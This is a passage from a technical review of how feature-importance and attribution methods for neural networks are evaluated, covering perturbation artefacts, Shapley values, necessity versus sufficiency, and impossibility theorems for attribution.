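The first column uses 50,000 photographs and averages over black, grey and blurred replacements. The second uses 5,000 confidently classified photographs, with black for deletion and blur for insertion. This change alone reverses the order of TIS and MDA. ROAD fills each gap from its surroundings and adds some noise, and MAS also accounts for the size of the scores. AHA leads TIS by 0.151 under MDA's settings but by only 0.012 on ROAD. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of AHA's lead depends on the test.

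AHA can also adjust its map to a particular photograph in a few extra steps, using the same objective. Three steps raise the insertion area from 0.611 to 0.649, which could reflect a better explanation or just a closer fit to the test. A separate experiment is more convincing because the right answer was known. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier on photographs in which a small white circle accompanied every pair of sunglasses. AHA had not been trained on images with the circle, but its map shifted onto the circle over five adjustment steps. They show this for only one class.

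Such planted features are useful whenever the analyst can retrain the network. When retraining is impossible, using several different tests is safer than using one. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that a method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another.

### Separating lost information from artefacts

A network's output may fall along a deletion curve because the network has lost evidence or because artifacts in the altered image disrupt its prediction. In *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2022) estimated an upper limit on the effect of artifacts for a ResNet-50 classifier. They blurred pixels in order of importance and measured the accumulated loss of accuracy as the area above the accuracy curve.

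Their reasoning starts from the opposite order, in which the least important pixels are blurred first. If blurring the least important 40% barely lowers accuracy, the artefacts from blurring that many pixels must be small. But the most important pixels may form a pattern that causes more artefacts. To allow for this, they blurred each photograph using another photograph's importance map, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. This map contains no information about the photograph being blurred, so if its two orders still lower accuracy by different amounts, the difference must come from the patterns. They added any such excess to the limit.

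| Ranking | Accumulated loss (× 100) | Most that artefacts could explain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 13% |
| integrated gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 11% |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 6% |
| squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 37% |

Artefacts are too small to change most of this ranking, although they could swap the two SmoothGrad methods. This limit on their size assumes that artefacts are not specific to one photograph. Masks found by a search can break this assumption, because the search may find a pattern that fools the network only on that photograph.

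Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, tried to remove the artefacts instead. They trained classifiers on images in which random pixels and small squares had been set to zero, so that the images altered for the test would resemble the training images. This training lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points on photographs of food, 1.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

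The training changed which methods looked best. On the food photographs, the area between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves rose from 11.6 to 67.7 for integrated gradients, a method that can give negative scores. It stayed at about 31 for squared SmoothGrad, whose scores are never negative. A negative score marks evidence against the class, so removing pixels with negative scores should raise the network's raw score for that class. This happened in the specially trained network but not in the ordinary one, where Brocki and Chung believe artefacts hid the effect.

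This result is compatible with the small artefacts in the earlier study, because that study used blur and measured accuracy, while the later one used zeros and raw scores. Training on damaged images may teach a network to rely on different features, so a ranking that does well on the new network may not suit the old one. The approach works best when the analyst can deploy the specially trained network. It protects only against random gaps, and Brocki and Chung suggest adding adversarial training to protect against patterns found by a search.

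An older procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked features from the training data and retrains the network at each removal level. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests because the network is always trained on data with those features removed, but they also consider it very computationally demanding. Brocki and Chung object that it measures how much information remains for a new network to learn from. In the four-feature network, retraining without feature a would show no drop in performance as long as feature b remained, even if the original network had used only a.

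### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use importance scores. It covers the output, the features, the replacement for missing features, the sampling design, the method's mathematical guarantees, the computing budget and seeds, weight or label randomisation, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. The item on features also covers whether the researchers smoothed, clipped or thresholded the scores before display, since these steps can hide disagreement between sizes.

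No item asks for the perturbation size. A study that depends on one should add:

- the measure of size, the values tried and the scale of each feature
- the replacement value, including its strength, such as the radius of a blur
- the measure of damage, such as a fall in probability, log-odds or raw score
- any weights, thresholds or tolerances, and how the analyst chose them
- the range of sizes over which the ranking held, with the agreement between sizes and between seeds

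The last item matters most to readers who want to reuse the result, and it can be short. For RISE on the four-feature network, with removed features set to 0 and exact averages instead of random samples, it would read, "a and b rank first when the masks keep less than 71% of the features. Above 71%, c ranks first, and above 86%, a and b rank last."

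## What the importance scores do and do not mean

A ranking that holds at every tested size can still mislead a reader who takes it as the answer to a different question. For the four-feature network, at least four different results are correct:

| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| removing one feature at a time | a 0, b 0, c 0.2, d 0.1 | How far does the output fall if only this feature is missing? |
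| Shapley values | a 0.35, b 0.35, c 0.2, d 0.1 | How much damage does removing this feature add on average, over every order of removal? |
| smallest destroying set | a and b | What is the smallest removal that flips the decision? |
| smallest sufficient set | a, or b | What is the least that keeps the decision positive by itself? |

The first row ranks a and b last, and the second ranks them first. The last two rows leave out c and d because a and b alone determine the decision when each feature is either fully present or fully removed. The rows conflict only if a reader takes them all as answers to "which feature matters most?"

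### What the Shapley value averages

The analyst could remove the four features in 24 orders. In half of them b is removed before a, so removing a adds 0.7 half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.35.

The average splits the joint damage of 0.7 equally between a and b, giving each 0.35. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it predicts the effect of a removal poorly, because no single removal of a does 0.35 damage.

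Shapley values add up to the damage from removing all the features, which is 1.0 here. This property is called completeness, and the one-at-a-time scores lack it because they add up to only 0.3. But any map can be rescaled to have the right total, as Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness*, so completeness can make an explanation look more exhaustive than it is. Even a flat map that gives each of the four features 0.25 would be complete.

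They propose a stricter condition. For many partly hidden versions of an image, the scores of the visible parts should add up to the network's response to those parts alone. They acknowledge that this is often impossible, so their method only minimises the mismatch. In the four-feature network, for example, the response is 0.7 to feature a alone, to b alone, and to the two together. The scores of a and b would each have to be 0.7 and also add up to 0.7, which is impossible. A list with one score per feature therefore cannot show that one feature is a backup for another, however the analyst computes the scores.

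### Necessary and sufficient features

A feature is necessary if the decision changes without it, and sufficient if the decision holds with that feature alone. Suppose a decision holds whenever feature a or feature b is present and changes when both are removed. Each feature is then sufficient but not necessary, and the pair is both necessary and sufficient.

*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that a feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction. By this test, none of the four features is necessary, even though the network relies on a and b.

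*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains predictions from time series, defines three probabilities for a mask:

- sufficiency: the chance that keeping only the selected part preserves the prediction, among cases where removing that part changes it
- necessity: the chance that removing the selected part changes the prediction, among cases where keeping only that part preserves it
- both: the chance that keeping only the part preserves the prediction and removing it changes the prediction

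If removed features are always set to 0, the pair a and b scores 1 for necessity, for sufficiency, and for the two combined. Feature a by itself scores 0 for necessity and 0 for the combined measure. Its probability of sufficiency is undefined because removing a never changes the decision, even though a alone is enough to preserve it. "Sufficiency" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

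The same gap between sufficiency and necessity appears in real networks. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the developers of I-GOS found photographs in which one small patch was enough to classify the object, but removing that patch did not reduce the classifier's confidence. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares the two properties for language models that cite three features behind a decision. The average rank correlation between them was 0.18 to 0.35 when the task was recommending advisors and 0.38 to 0.87 when it was monitoring prompts. Rankings of three features are coarse, but the averages show that one property does not reliably predict the other.

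Work on counterfactuals uses "sufficient" and "necessary" differently. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* defines a sufficient reason as a set of new values that changes the decision, and a necessary reason as a part of the input for which changing all of its values always changes the decision. One example is a classifier that recommends an outing. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountains on mild days for a friend who likes climbing or on freezing days for one who likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading gets the cinema. Changing the weather to hot gives the beach, so hot weather is a sufficient reason. Changing it to mild still gives the cinema, so the weather is not a necessary reason.

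The weather matters here for some replacement values and not for others. This input has no necessary reason, and the paper proves that no method can find one for every input. So "the decision needs this feature" usually means that the decision changes when this particular value replaces the feature's original value.

### A zero does not show that a feature is unused

Feature a scores zero under one-at-a-time removal because it has a backup. A Shapley value can instead be zero because opposite effects cancel. For example, a network with two features, p and q, might return 0 with neither, 0.3 with p alone, 0.5 with q alone and 0.2 with both. Adding p raises the output by 0.3 when q is absent and lowers it by 0.3 when q is present, so p's Shapley value is 0.

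To avoid such accidents, many scientists average the absolute Shapley values over a whole dataset and discard features with a low average. They usually estimate these values with SHAP, a popular family of methods. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can still discard a feature that affects the output. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring and the output depends on both features, yet the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP combines feature values from different examples, and many of these combinations fall off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the outputs there to cancel the feature's effect.

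To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing and averaging the scores. They prove that a feature's score is then zero throughout the range of the shuffled data exactly when the output does not depend on that feature anywhere in that range. With this shuffling, a small average score also means that the feature can have only a limited effect on the output.

Shuffling produces the unnatural inputs that other researchers try to avoid. Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object that mixing values from different examples shows behaviour that is irrelevant to the data the model operates on. As with artefacts, whether to use such inputs depends on the purpose. Proving that a feature is unused requires looking for its effect on all inputs, including unnatural ones, but explaining ordinary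 predictions does not.

### What a mask or a minimal set leaves out

A mask does not rank the features inside it. If the most damaging removal of three features is a, b and c, the mask does not show whether a and b do 0.7 of the damage and c only 0.2. Chockler and colleagues formally define responsibility so that every pixel in a minimal sufficient set of n pixels scores 1/n, unless it also belongs to a smaller such set. Mask values between 0 and 1 cannot be used as a ranking either, because a value of 0.5 at the edge of a mask may come only from smoothing.

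To show what each part of a sufficient region adds, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, draw a graph that starts from minimal sufficient regions, removes one patch at a time and shows the classifier's confidence after each removal. In a study, they asked 100 participants which of two partly hidden versions of a photograph the classifier would score higher. Those who saw the graphs answered correctly significantly more often than those who saw ordinary importance maps.

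A minimal set also need not be the only one. Shitole and colleagues divided 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and searched for minimal regions that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. About 80% of the photographs had such a region covering roughly a fifth of the image or less. The table shows how many different regions their widest search found per photograph:

| Regions found | No patch in common | At most one patch in common |
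|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

For most photographs the search found one region, but for nearly a fifth it found at least two with no patch in common. This breakdown implies an average of about 1.2 such regions per photograph, but the paper reports 1.87. Either way, the counts are lower limits, because narrower searches found fewer alternatives.

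Chockler and colleagues give an example in which a person stands in front of a bus. One sufficient set lies around the rear wheel, and another lies mostly around the front wheel but includes a very small piece of the rear one. A reader who saw only the first set might conclude that the classifier would fail with the rear wheel hidden. The second set makes that less certain, and covering the whole rear wheel would show whether the classifier fails.

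### The network, the world and the viewer

Removing a feature changes the network's input, so the resulting damage to the output is a real effect of that change. It is not the effect of changing the thing that the feature measures. For example, if a network forecasts storms from a barometer reading, replacing the reading may change the forecast completely, but it has no effect on the weather.

Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing a feature's importance to a prediction with its causal effect in the world. They note that most scoring methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Chockler and colleagues point out that covering one pixel in a photograph leaves the others unchanged, because a classifier works on the data and not on the scene. In the world, one change often brings others. A loan applicant who takes a second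 job raises both income and working hours, so a score for income alone may not predict how the bank's model will respond to that applicant.

Some methods do not intervene on the network. Li and Ting's method, DFAX, scores a feature by how common its value is among inputs with the same predicted class, minus how common it is among the other inputs. Suppose the data for the four-feature network included a fifth feature, e, that always equals a but that the network ignores. Removing e would not change the network's output, whichever other features were also removed, but DFAX would give e the same score as a. That score describes an association in the data, which can be useful, but it is not evidence that the network uses e. Li and Ting note that the formula also works with true labels instead of predictions, in which case it describes the data without any classifier.

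Even when a network does rely on a feature, another network trained on the same data may not. If two features always agree in the training data, one network may learn to use the first and another the second, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping linear information. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that there are equally good models that rank the features differently. A ranking that is faithful to each network must therefore change between networks, so it is weak evidence about which feature matters outside them. An analyst can avoid a false conclusion by reporting such features as a group.

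A mask that covers the object shows where the evidence lies but not which property of it the network uses. If the mask covers a dog's coat, the network may be recognising the texture of the fur, the outline of the body or the colour. Telling these apart requires a perturbation that changes one property and keeps the others, such as giving the dog a different texture inside the same outline. The evidence can also be surprisingly small. In one of Chockler and colleagues' examples, less than 1% of a photograph is enough for the label "ladybug", although a person looking at the full picture sees the whole insect.

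### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Scores at one size do not predict the damage at another, and Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a general version of this. They treat an explanation as a simple formula, usually linear, that imitates the network over some set of changes to the input. They call that set a neighbourhood. Eight common methods fit this description, and six of them show the range:

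| Method | Changes that the formula imitates |
|---|---|
| occlusion | one feature at a time |
| LIME | random combinations, with more weight on small removals |
| KernelSHAP | random combinations, weighted to give Shapley values |
| SmoothGrad | random noise on every feature |
| gradient | the same noise as it shrinks to nothing |
| integrated gradients | the whole input, scaled down by one random factor |

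The removal methods match the network's outputs, while the gradient methods in the table match its slopes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same framework.

For a given network, let D be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove that, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least D. This is because the explanation is itself one of those formulas, so its error must be at least D on some input, and a neighbourhood can always include that input.

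For linear formulas and the four-feature network, D is 0.175. The table shows how far three formulas are from the true output when c and d are present:

| Formula | Error with a and b present | Error with one of them removed | Error with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 + 0.2c + 0.1d (one-at-a-time scores) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.35a + 0.35b + 0.2c + 0.1d (Shapley values) | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| the Shapley formula + 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

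The best formula depends on which changes the analyst wants to predict. The first is exact for single removals but fails badly for the pair, while the second is exact for the pair but fails for single removals. The third has the smallest possible worst-case error, but it is wrong even for the intact input.

The theorem rules nothing out when the network is linear, because D is then zero and one formula can fit everywhere. It also proves only the existence of a bad neighbourhood, which may lie far from any change of interest. Han and colleagues conclude that once the analyst has specified the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one that fits it.

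One experiment illustrated the theorem with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. In 100 test cases, it changed the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when these features were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added to them. The choice of test therefore largely determined which methods appeared to rank features best.

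### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from a score how the network responds to a given change, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The scoring method is complete, and it is linear in the sense that, if the network simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
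- The method compares the input with a baseline, which may be one reference input or a whole dataset, and at least part of that baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The network could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces farther away. Networks built from ReLU units can do this.

Under these conditions, suppose a user sees only the score and must decide which of two behaviours the network has. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of deciding correctly in the two cases, each for the least favourable network. The theorem is:

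specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0, so by completeness the score must equal f(1) − f(0). The first network is f(x) = x. The second rises as 3x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both give x a score of 1. Lowering x to 0.9 lowers the first output to 0.9 but raises the second to 1.1. The score equals the change in output between x = 0 and x = 1, but it gives no information about the effect of a small change in x.

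Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied whether the scores are more reliable for a simple family of curves and for trained networks. For the curves, which have one random coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

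The theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, which excludes one-at-a-time removal and mask searches. This exclusion does not show that those methods are reliable, and Bilodeau and colleagues also note that nobody has established mathematically when mask searches such as Fong and Vedaldi's are. Sarpong and Commey therefore describe the theorem too broadly when they say it shows that no scoring method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

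Agreement between several complete methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar scores. The methods can therefore agree because they share these axioms, even when their scores don't answer the user's question.

### Asking about a stated change

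The best reply to both results is to state the change and run the network on it. A user who wants to know whether removing a and b flips the decision needs one run. For a range of changes, Bilodeau and colleagues propose drawing random values from the range, running the network on each and checking whether the output moves. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least:

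1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here n is the number of runs, δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% probability of detecting the effect of one feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, about 20,000 runs give a probability above 90%.

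The limit L is an extra fact about the network, and later work suggests that some such fact is essential. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well those functions can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if we assume only that the model is smooth, and SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

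These explanations become informative when the user knows that the model is simple or changes slowly, for example that a tree is shallow or that a limit like L holds. Gradients also become informative if someone guarantees that they hold throughout a region around the input. Verified explanations offer a related guarantee, since they cover every change within a stated radius. Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such additions, current explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for meeting the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

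Direct testing is limited because someone has to think of the right change to test. With 50 features, there are 1,225 pairs and more than two million sets of five. Scores and masks can help narrow the choice. In the four-feature network, a and b have equal Shapley values, which is a reason to remove them separately and then together. Those tests are enough to reveal the backup.
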